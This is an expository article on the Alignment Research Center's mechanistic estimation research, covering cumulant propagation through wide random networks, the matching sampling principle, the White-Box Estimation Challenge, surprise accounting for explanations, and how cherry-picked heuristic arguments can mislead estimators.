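The factorized version uses a pattern in the tables of cumulants to compress them. A multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 256 has 65,536 entries, but a single list of 256 numbers is enough to rebuild it. Similarly, a table of cumulants of order *K* ≥ 3 has a compressed form of size *n*ᴷ⁻¹ instead of *n*ᴷ, and both updates preserve that form. The final estimate is the same as in the basic version. In wide networks, the factorized version takes about *n* times less computation, but its computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so the basic version takes less in a deep enough network.

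Neurons that appear more than once in a cumulant need separate treatment. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink with width, so dropping the later terms of the series does real damage. For ReLU under a standard Gaussian, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25, when the true figure is 0.341. Wu and colleagues avoid this by expanding the square of the activation function as well as the function itself. The average of ReLU(*x*)² is exactly 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.159, gives 0.341. They call cumulants of powers, such as κ(A², B), power cumulants, and they recover the ordinary ones with identities such as

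κ(A, A, B) = κ(A², B) − 2 E[A] κ(A, B)

When *K* is odd, Wu and colleagues also keep a single number, the sum of the cumulants of order *K* + 1 in which the neurons appear in pairs. Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times are unusually large, so a method that stopped at an odd *K* would miss some as large as those it tracks. For *K* = 1 the sum is the total variance of the layer, which is why their version of mean propagation includes a variance. When they removed both this sum and the power cumulants, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

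The augmented version is an intermediate option that keeps more of the next order's table, though still only a small fraction. It lowers the error but takes more time, so someone with a fixed computing budget has more choices than the four values of *K* in the table.

### Fitting a simpler distribution at each layer

Much of this predates ARC. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton gave formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of ReLU and several other activation functions with a Gaussian input. Later researchers studied how uncertainty about an input spreads through a network, and in 2018 Gast and Roth did this by carrying means and variances from layer to layer. In 2022 Fischer and others showed how to apply cumulants and Hermite series to MLPs, and used the method to train small models on images of handwritten digits, though their implementation stopped at covariances. Wright and others published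 the full covariance series for neural networks in 2024. Wu and colleagues credit all of this work. Their additions include a working algorithm for any order, the power cumulants, and an analysis of how the error shrinks with width.

Gabriel Wu's thesis places covariance propagation in a broader family of methods, which he calls deduction-projection estimators. These alternate between two steps. The deduction step calculates exactly how the next operation changes the current distribution. The projection step replaces the result, which is usually too complicated to store, with the closest distribution of some simpler type. Without the projections the final answer would be exact, so the only guesswork is in choosing the simpler type and how to measure closeness.

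Covariance propagation uses Gaussians as the simpler type and defines closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The closest Gaussian by this measure has the same means and covariances as the original distribution, so the projection only requires calculating those. Engineers have long used a similar procedure, assumed density filtering, to update estimates as new measurements arrive.

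Even in this simple case, the exact covariance of two ReLU outputs has no simple closed form. One can calculate it numerically, or apply ReLU to one neuron at a time and fit a new Gaussian after each. The thesis favors numerical calculation, even if it uses some sampling, because a two-variable problem is small enough to cover thoroughly. Fitting a new Gaussian after every neuron would probably be less accurate, since each fit adds error.

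Other simple types of distribution might suit other networks. The thesis suggests mixtures of several Gaussians, or sums of independent features that each vary along one direction. Choosing the type would be a way of supplying advice, because it determines which kinds of structure the estimator can represent. However, cumulant propagation beyond covariances does not fit the scheme neatly, because no probability distribution has a nonzero third cumulant and zeros at every higher order.

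### Where the method goes wrong

Default assumptions that are each sensible can be inconsistent together. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* are three copies of the same standard Gaussian number, and we want to estimate the average of (*X* − *Y* + *Z*)². The expression inside the brackets equals *X*, so the answer is 1. With no information about how the three are related, the estimate is 3, the sum of their variances. If the estimator then accounts for *X* equaling *Y* and *Y* equaling *Z*, but leaves the covariance of *X* and *Z* at 0, the estimate becomes −1, which is impossible for the average of a square.

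Christiano and colleagues encountered the same problem when they tracked only a chosen set of relations. Their estimator sometimes gave negative averages for squares and probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. Terence Tao's version of the presumption treats two quantities as independent only after allowing for whatever is known to connect them. This handles the three copies correctly. Since *Y* connects *X* and *Z*, their covariance is 1 and the estimate is 1. Christiano and colleagues did not find a general algorithm for applying this rule to partly known relations.

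The Gaussian approximation also becomes less accurate when each neuron adds up few inputs. In narrow networks, Wu and colleagues found that raising *K* could make estimates worse. Errors also build up with depth, because each layer's errors carry over to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most in proportion to the number of layers raised to the power *K*, while the error of random sampling does not grow with depth. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for a chatbot's inputs.

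These errors are hard to notice from the estimate alone. Cumulant propagation gives the same number every time, so repeating it doesn't show how far off that number is. With random sampling, one can draw a second batch of inputs and see how much the answer changes.

Training creates the most serious difficulty. Cumulants above the second order are small in a wide random network because its weights have no pattern, and higher orders are typically smaller still. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network. An extreme example shows how wrong an estimate with a low *K* could then be. Ten independent numbers are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an eleventh is the product of the ten. Any ten of the eleven are independent, so every cumulant that links two to ten of them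 is 0, but the cumulant that links all eleven is 1. A method with *K* = 4 would estimate that the product of all eleven averages 0, when it is always 1.

Raising *K* to 11 would solve this, but a full table of eleventh-order cumulants for a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10²⁶ entries. Tracking only the one cumulant that matters would take almost no computation if someone identified it. Christiano and colleagues described a simple form of such advice in 2022, as a list of the cumulants to track, with all others set to 0. ARC now hopes to update some form of advice after each training step, so that it reflects the structure as it forms. ARC compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and this updating to the inductive step, which it expects to be much more difficult.

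## Comparing the estimate with random sampling

For the network of width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation up to the third order takes about 11 billion operations, even in the factorized version. The same amount of computation is enough to run about 16,000 random inputs through the network and average the outputs. Sampling also works for any network, requires no knowledge of its internals, and has a predictable error. An estimate computed from the weights is therefore worth its computation only if it improves on sampling. Before the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted this standard, it had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough.

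### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can always do at least as well as random sampling. Each type of network has one estimator, which must work for every setting of the weights. The advice can depend on the weights, but its length can be at most proportional to the number of weights.

The estimator also receives a tolerance, ε, which limits its computing time and error by comparison with random sampling. Averaging 1/ε² random outputs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the output's variance. The estimator's error must be no larger than this, and its computing time can be at most proportional to that of 1/ε² runs of the network. With ε = 0.01, for example, it has the time of roughly ten thousand runs, and its error must typically be within 1 percent of the output's standard deviation.

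ARC believes the principle because a gap between a default estimate and the truth, if it is too large to be chance, should have a cause that advice can identify. Suppose a program takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. Presuming independence gives an estimated average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the gap arises because different parts of the program reuse the same bits, the advice can identify the reuse, and the estimator can correct for it without running the program. Alternatively, perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the program happens to return 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations, with no explanation for that number. If the advice identifies the 90 irrelevant bits, the estimator can still get the exact average by running the program once for each combination of the first ten.

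The ten-bit program also shows why ARC claims only that the estimator matches random sampling. With only 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and guess 0.5 for the rest, for a typical error of about 0.011. A sampler with the same number of runs has a typical error of about 0.022, so the advice only halves the error. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but has not demonstrated them.

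Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. Their intuition for it is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing carefully what to check. If the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each program's strategy.

### Why the estimator needs a random context

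As described so far, the principle has a loophole. The advice could state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. This would be fast and perfectly accurate but would explain nothing about the network.

ARC closes the loophole by splitting the network's input into a context *c* and the remaining input *x*. The advice depends only on the weights, so whoever writes it does not know which context will come up. The estimator then receives a random context and must estimate the average output over *x* for that context. For a chatbot, the context might be a user's question, and *x* might be the random choices the model makes while writing its answer. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the advice cannot list an answer for each. If θ stands for the weights, π for the advice, *G* for the estimator and *M* for the network, the condition on the error is

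E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(θ, c, x)]]

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs. ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could itself encode a complicated program, and no advice written beforehand could explain every program.

### What "mechanistic" means

The principle would also be trivial if the estimator did not have to be mechanistic, because it could ignore the advice and draw random samples. The principle therefore depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition.

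ARC illustrates the difference between a mechanistic estimator and a sampler with a network that takes *n* bits as input. The advice contains a simple argument that the average output is 0 and no other information about the network's structure. The network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would return 1, because it treats the tested inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20 bits. It counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the default of 0 for the rest, since the advice gives no reason to think they resemble the ones it checked.

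If the network always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is almost completely wrong until someone supplies an explanation. ARC believes a short explanation would exist in that case. The example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may run the network, as long as it draws no conclusions about inputs it has not run.

ARC's quick test, which it acknowledges is not entirely correct, is whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Its researchers agree on the term's meaning well enough to guide their own work, but without a definition, outsiders cannot always tell whether a particular method confirms the principle.

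### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is Wu and colleagues' result for wide MLPs. The estimator needs no advice in this setting because the random weights serve as the context and there are no other weights for the advice to describe.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, factorized cumulant propagation can match the error of sampling while reducing computation by a factor of the width *n*. The theorem covers target errors of about 1/*n*² or smaller. It gives no guarantee for any single network, because it describes how computation grows with width and bounds the error averaged over random weights.

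Suppose the target mean squared error is 1/*n*ᴷ. Sampling needs about *n*ᴷ inputs, and running each one takes about *n*² operations per layer, so the total grows in proportion to *n*ᴷ⁺². Factorized cumulant propagation to order *K* reaches the same target in about *n*ᴷ operations when *K* is at least 3, which is *n*² times fewer. But *K* must be a whole number, so a target slightly stricter than 1/*n*ᴷ⁻¹ still requires order *K*, while sampling needs only slightly more than *n*ᴷ⁻¹ inputs. The algorithm is then only about *n* times faster, which is the speedup guaranteed by the theorem. The basic version takes *n* times longer, so Wu and colleagues prove only that it matches sampling.

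The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show which method is better at a realistic width. Wu and colleagues therefore tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five sets of random weights. They used the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random outputs as the correct answer for each network. This average has a mean squared error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ times the variance, but sampling with the estimators' budgets would be much less accurate.

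At a width of 256, the factorized versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of operations in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the estimates became worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. This fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth, under which going from two to eight hidden layers could multiply the error by up to 64 for *K* = 3 and 256 for *K* = 4. According to the theorem, the method would outperform sampling again in a wide enough network of the same depth.

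Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with a sequence that covers the space more evenly, did not close the gap. Wu and colleagues used a standard type called scrambled Sobol sequences, which reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10 compared with ordinary sampling. Networks with GELU or tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU networks.

The advantage depends on the power cumulants and the extra sum for odd *K*. Without them, the method falls behind sampling in wide networks. ARC writes that it found these details only because it started trying to beat sampling.

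The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and in running time the method is often slower than sampling. A small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, and ARC made no serious attempt to optimize the code. The count also excludes redundant arithmetic that the code performs on symmetric tables, which better software could skip. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work would fix the speed problem, but they have not done it. The same paper includes tests on rare outputs, where the advantage over sampling was larger, and a small training experiment, where the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

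### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC has also tested the principle on mathematical problems that involve no trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* estimates the average of a product of many random factors, all of the same form.

One example uses random half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat boundary through the center of a sphere. The problem is to find the chance that a random point on the sphere lies in all *k* half-spaces, which is also the chance that all *k* neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active. If the boundaries were all perpendicular, the answer would be exactly 1/2ᵏ, but random boundaries are only nearly perpendicular, and the estimator has to account for the deviations.

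Another example is a random logical formula made of *k* clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*," all of which must be true. Each clause is true for seven-eighths of all assignments, so if we presume the clauses are independent, we estimate that (7/8)ᵏ of assignments satisfy the formula. The actual fraction differs because clauses share variables.

ARC's method is another deduction-projection estimator, which multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result. Because the remaining factors are random draws from a known distribution, the method can drop the parts of the running product that are least likely to affect the final average. For half-spaces and logical formulas, it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

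Matrix permanents are harder. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum, over every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, of the product of the chosen entries. When the entries are random zeros and ones, ARC's method still does worse than sampling. When they are randomly +1 or −1, matching sampling is trivial because the products are uncorrelated and almost completely cancel. A 20 by 20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion such products, and their average is typically around 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in size, so guessing 0 is more accurate than averaging any feasible number of sampled products. A method can therefore beat sampling on a particular problem without being a good general method.

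### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the random-network problem to outsiders through a contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program's score, where lower is better, is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of a fixed operation budget it used. The share has a minimum value, to discourage inaccurate estimates that use little compute. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and language models may write the code. At the launch, ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

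In the first main phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organizers used a network 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep and raised the total prizes to more than $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The compute budget was enough to run about 65,000 inputs through the network.

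Many of the strongest published entries used chosen inputs instead of random ones. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so the effect of the input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction needs testing. Several teams used a fixed set of 66,048 directions, made of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups are equally close to perpendicular. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that an entry of this kind scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

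*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of contestants' write-ups compiled with help from a language model, reports that one contestant, Kellen Heraty, proved a limit on this approach. For an idealized, infinitely wide network of this depth, no fixed set of the same number of directions with nonnegative weights could lower the expected error by more than about 0.02 percent. Further gains would have to come from other changes, such as reducing the computation or adapting the method to the particular network.

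Team Puffi found one such source. Its entry started from the same set of directions and corrected the result with an analytical estimate of the ninth-layer activations, which lowered the final error by 17.6 percent. The entry scored about seven times better than ordinary sampling. The team also submitted an estimator that uses no sampling. Its error at the last layer was less than a quarter of that of third-order cumulant propagation, but it still scored about 2.5 times worse than ordinary sampling.

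These scores come from the public leaderboard, and AIcrowd was still re-running the entries on new networks when it opened the second phase. The survey reports that two entries disappeared from the leaderboard after a rescoring, and that their scores had been far better than any published technique could explain. Nobody has publicly explained how they worked.

The contest also showed that "mechanistic" is vague. A method that uses a fixed set of directions involves no random sampling, so it could pass ARC's quick test. But it still runs the network many times and assumes that the tested inputs are representative, which ARC's example of the 100 inputs rules out. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) takes the stricter view that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling is simply running the network many times. Pepper's entry instead carried approximate cumulants through all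 32 layers and used a learned component to correct them.

For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive, and this appears to have worked. *Everything we tried*, published in September by the contestant 504aldo, describes in detail an entry that ranked about tenth at the time. The third-order algorithm of Wu and colleagues would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7, so 504aldo rearranged the calculation, compressed the contributions of older layers, and used faster matrix multiplication. A rough treatment of the fourth-order cumulants, which needs only one extra number per layer, halved the error. The entry used about a quarter of the budget and, by 504aldo's account, did about 200 times better than sampling. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of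 the code under 504aldo's direction. The leading entries scored better, with methods their creators had not published.

In the results from the paper and the contest, the number of layers divided by the width largely determines whether cumulants beat sampling, as the conjectured error formula predicts.

| Hidden layers × width | Layers ÷ width | Sampling-free method compared with ordinary sampling | Source |
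|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times less error | Wu and colleagues |
| 4 × 256 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times less error | Wu and colleagues |
| 16 × 1,024 | 1/64 | Score about 200 times better | 504aldo |
| 8 × 256 | 1/32 | Worse at fourth order | Wu and colleagues |
| 32 × 256 | 1/8 | Score about 2.5 times worse | jamesrahenry |

The contest figures compare scores, which also reward low computation, and the last row describes only Team Puffi's sampling-free entry. The best entries from a two-month public contest may also fall short of the best possible algorithm for a deep, narrow network. Still, ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling, and so far that has held only for networks that are wide relative to their depth.

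### What random weights leave untested

A random network is an easy case for the principle because it has no structure for advice to describe. These results therefore do not test whether advice can make up for what an estimator would otherwise miss.

The guarantee is also an average over random draws of the weights. Training can produce networks that would almost never arise by chance, and an algorithm that is accurate for nearly every random network could be wrong for all of these. The contest entries rely even more on randomness. 504aldo fitted some of the estimator's constants to eight of the contest's random networks, and there is no reason to expect the same constants to work after training. Even for random weights, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the target error keeps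 shrinking.

The inputs are also simple. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the input distribution has no formula and the estimator can only sample from it.

Finally, the networks are all MLPs. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed random transformers and random recurrent networks among the cases it had yet to solve. Each layer of an MLP has its own weights, but a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a chance pattern in them affects every step. Recurrent networks can also carry out any computation a computer can, given enough steps. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, and thinks an estimator for random recurrent networks might be major progress toward one that works in general.

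## Scoring an explanation and checking it for cherry-picking

Estimating the output of a random network did not require judging an explanation, but a trained network has structure to explain, and two researchers may explain it differently. Choosing between their explanations requires a measure of how much each one explains and some protection against explanations that rely on true but one-sided facts.

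### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) scores explanations with a method it calls surprise accounting. The unit comes from information theory, in which an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. One coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten coins all landing heads carry 10 bits, and a certain event carries none. The formula is

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

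An explanation's score is the sum of two surprises, and a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which comes from features that the network must have for the explanation to fit but that nobody had reason to expect. A feature that was as likely to be absent as present adds 1 bit. The second is how surprising the behavior still is to someone who knows the explanation.

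These quantities play the same roles as a proof's length and the tightness of its bound. Length is a number of operations and a bound on accuracy is a percentage, so there is no obvious way to add them and decide whether the cubic max-of-k proof explains more than a shorter, weaker one. Surprise accounting measures both in bits.

Surprise accounting resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a statistical model for each adjustable parameter and for fitting the data badly. But statisticians use that criterion to choose a model. Given a circuit that always outputs TRUE, a method of that kind would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and tries to explain why that particular circuit behaves as it does.

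### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each combine the same eight inputs in pairs through seven gates, and a final gate joins the two halves. Each gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE only when both of its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE when at least one is. Any line into a gate may carry a NOT, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every possible input.

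Eight binary inputs have 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits. A proof that checks every combination also has 256 cases.

The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to state if AND and OR were equally likely. An OR of two unrelated coin flips is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and all 256 carry about 106.25 bits. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

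The next observation is about the NOTs. The two halves have the same layout, so each line in the top half pairs with a line in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs in the first layer, exactly one line carries a NOT. In the other seven pairs, which include the two lines into the final gate, either both lines carry a NOT or neither does. These 15 coincidences add 15 bits to the total.

Corresponding gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time, as unrelated coin flips would. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the gate types yet, so the two cases count as equally likely, and a correlation of −1 between the inputs becomes −0.5 between the outputs. The correlation halves at each of the next two layers, reaching −0.125 at the final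 gate. The chance that both of its inputs are FALSE is then 0.21875 instead of 0.25, so the chance of TRUE is 0.78125. The 256 outputs carry about 91.17 bits, bringing the total to about 107.17 bits.

The last observation is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Corresponding gates must then give opposite outputs, because "not both" means the same as "at least one is not." The bottom half therefore computes the negation of the top half, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

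| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation is a proof in this case, but not always. For example, ARC would not expect to improve on treating the output of a cryptographic hash function as random.

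The table also suggests that good explanations may be hard to find. The pattern of NOTs took 15 bits to specify and saved 15.08, so someone looking only for clear improvements might have dropped it, although it makes up most of the final explanation. The Alignment Research Center has proposed searching by gradient descent, the method of small steps used to train networks. The search would start from a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters and change them to lower the total surprise. It could stall where changes barely lower the total, as with the NOTs.

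The bit counts also depend on an assumption about which circuits were possible. If all 16 possible two-input gates had been equally likely, noticing the OR would have taken 4 bits instead of 1. ARC acknowledges that its choice was somewhat arbitrary and that the lack of a principled choice is an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting.

Another difficulty is that the example starts from the known fact that the output is always TRUE, but nobody can check every input of a large network. ARC suggests starting from a weaker fact that sampling can establish, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 percent of inputs. The 23-bit explanation is probably still the best explanation of that fact, and it shows that the output is TRUE on the remaining inputs too.

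### When to stop looking

Someone who has reached 23 bits might wonder whether a shorter explanation exists. ARC's test compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, also measured in bits. Selecting something that would turn up by chance once in 2ᵏ attempts takes *k* bits of optimization.

An ARC researcher made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it, negating the copy, and joining the halves with an OR. About one in 2²³ (8.4 million) random circuits with this layout would have all of the patterns in the table, which corresponds to 23 bits of optimization. The total surprise matches this, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless some further pattern arose by accident. If the search had stopped at 107 bits, the gap of 84 bits would have shown that something was missing.

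The same test applies to a network that has memorized facts, such as the four-digit phone extensions of 1,000 employees. Each extension has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so the total without an explanation is about 13,300 bits. A lookup table takes about 13,300 bits to write down and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total stays the same. If the company assigned the extensions at random, training had to supply about that much optimization to get them all right. No explanation can then do better than the lookup table, so the table is good enough by ARC's standard.

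Now suppose that extensions in each of the company's ten departments start with their own two digits, and that the network works out these digits from the employee's department. Writing down the ten pairs of digits takes 66 bits, and writing down the last two digits of every extension takes about 6,640. Even with some extra bits to describe how the weights encode the departments, the total is about half that of the lookup table. This better explanation also gives the first two digits of a new employee's extension.

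Applying the test to a real network requires knowing how much optimization went into each behavior. The circuit's designer knew this because he built it. For trained networks, ARC expects it will need to build the explanation during training, partly to cover backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone planted to appear on a particular trigger.

### True arguments that mislead

A valid heuristic argument can take someone further from the truth, which a valid proof never does. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1, and nobody knows which, so the estimate of their sum is 0. Someone then proves that *A* is +1, which raises the estimate to 1. But *B* and *C* are both −1, so the true sum is −1, and the correct argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2.

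That was bad luck, but a person who chooses the arguments can do the same thing on purpose. Suppose there are 1,000 such numbers, of which 510 are +1 and 490 are −1, so the true sum is 20. Each argument works out one of the numbers. Someone who wants a low estimate can present only the arguments for the 490 that are −1, which lowers the estimate to −490. Presenting only the other 510 raises it to 510. Every argument in both sets is correct, but both estimates are far worse than the original guess of 0.

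Anyone who knew the true sum could catch this cherry-picking with surprise accounting. With no explanation, a sum of exactly 20 has about 6 bits of surprise. Listing the 490 numbers takes 490 bits, and the sum can then be 20 only if all 510 remaining numbers are +1, which adds 510 bits of surprise. But an estimator is most useful when nobody knows the true value.

Christiano and colleagues show that cherry-picking can also defeat a debate in which one side argues for a high estimate and the other for a low one. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 numbers are 2 and the other 2,000 are −1, so the sum is 0. The sides take turns revealing one number, with the high side always choosing a 2 and the low side a −1. The estimate rises by 1 per round and reaches 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. The low side could then catch up by revealing the rest. In the paper's version, the list never ends and later numbers count for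 less and less. The true sum is finite, but the estimate rises forever.

Proving limits on a quantity does not prevent cherry-picking either. The paper describes a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, yet someone choosing the arguments could swing its estimate from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back as often as they liked.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that to interpret an estimate based on untrusted arguments, one must know how the arguments were selected. If a person looked for the strongest argument for a high estimate and found only a weak one, that is evidence for a lower estimate. An estimator that receives only the arguments cannot take this into account. They think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities, such as infinite sums that converge only because their positive and negative terms cancel. They write that if it affected quantities in general, it would call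 into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments.

### What an estimator should satisfy

The 2022 paper also lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, whatever arguments it receives:

- The estimate of a constant, such as 7, is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of 2*X* + 3*Y* is twice the estimate of *X* plus three times the estimate of *Y*.
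- Any proof that *X* is at least 0 has a matching heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at 0 or above, even if the estimator receives other arguments too.
- An argument that has nothing to do with *X* does not change the estimate of *X*.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- The presumption of independence applies to any *X* and *Y* that no argument connects.

The list does not require every argument to improve the estimate, because the example of *A*, *B* and *C* rules that out.

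Simple estimators can fail these requirements. For example, an estimator might return the midpoint of the bounds someone has proved for a quantity. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Then the products *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) are each 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each. These estimates add up to 2, but the products always add up to 1 because exactly one of them is 1.

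Cumulant propagation has all the properties except respect for proofs. It can give a negative estimate for the average of a square even when it tracks cumulants of several orders. Suppose *X* has a mean of 0, a variance of 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If cumulant propagation does not track the sixth cumulant, it treats that cumulant as 0 and estimates the average of (100*X* − *X*³)² to be below −8,000. One could replace every such negative estimate with 0, but Christiano and colleagues reject this fix because it discards the information behind the estimate and breaks linearity. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

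The paper also proposes a test of whether cherry-picked arguments can mislead the estimator. The test uses questions that already have a convincing heuristic answer, such as the number of twin primes below some large number. Given a formal version of the accepted argument, the estimator should return roughly that answer, and no set of additional arguments, however misleading, should move its estimate far. A programmer could cheat by storing the answers in the estimator, so the paper proposes keeping a large private set of questions for testing.

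### Errors the estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which ARC published in 2024, adds the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if the information available to the estimator suggests that its estimate is too low, the estimate should already be higher.

For example, take the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the 20 whole numbers from 101 to 120. The default estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate of their sum is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. Before anyone works out that second digit, the best prediction of the next estimate is the current one, 90.5.

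ARC first tried to state the principle in terms of the estimator's views about itself. Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of that set. The iterated estimation property is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′)

Given only the arguments in Π′, the estimator should predict that its estimate given all of Π will equal its current estimate. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its current error and any estimate based on arguments it has already used.

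ARC found these properties appealing but of little use for designing an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a rule that ignores the extra arguments and returns G(*Y* | Π′) whenever the question is about the estimator's own output, but this would not make any other estimate more sensible. The questions in these equations also include the estimator's own code, so the equations do not determine its answers to simple questions.

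ARC then replaced the outer estimate with an actual average over many questions drawn from some distribution. For a quantity *X* that can vary from question to question, called a predictor, the condition is

E[(*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) *X*] = 0

ARC calls an estimator that meets this condition accurate with respect to *X*. Suppose each question has the form *Y* = 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the estimate is 3*b*. The error is 2*a*, which averages 0, so the estimate is right on average. But the average of 2*a* times *a* is 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to *a*, and adding some multiple of *a* would improve it. If an estimator is accurate with respect to several predictors, adding multiples of them cannot reduce its average squared error. Linear regression finds the best weighted sum of a set of predictors, so it always produces an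 estimator that is accurate with respect to each of them.

The weights are hard to compute. ARC tested the idea on the average product of *n* jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. This equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables have about 650 million such pairings. A computer can quickly add up the terms for some large groups of pairings, so these partial sums are natural predictors. But the paper proves that finding the exact regression weights for even two of them is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Approximating the weights by sampling can also fail, because small errors in measuring how much the groups overlap can produce very large errors in the weights.

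Matrix permanents led to a different objection. One can estimate a permanent from the row sums, the column sums, or the sum of the whole matrix. For a 2 by 2 matrix with 100 in one corner and 0 everywhere else, the row and column estimates are both 0, which is correct, but the whole-matrix estimate is 1,250. Regression over random Gaussian matrices adds the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the whole-matrix estimate, so it gives a negative answer here, which is impossible for a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate gives 0, and never gives a negative answer for nonnegative matrices. Yet this more sensible method is not accurate over any natural distribution of matrices.

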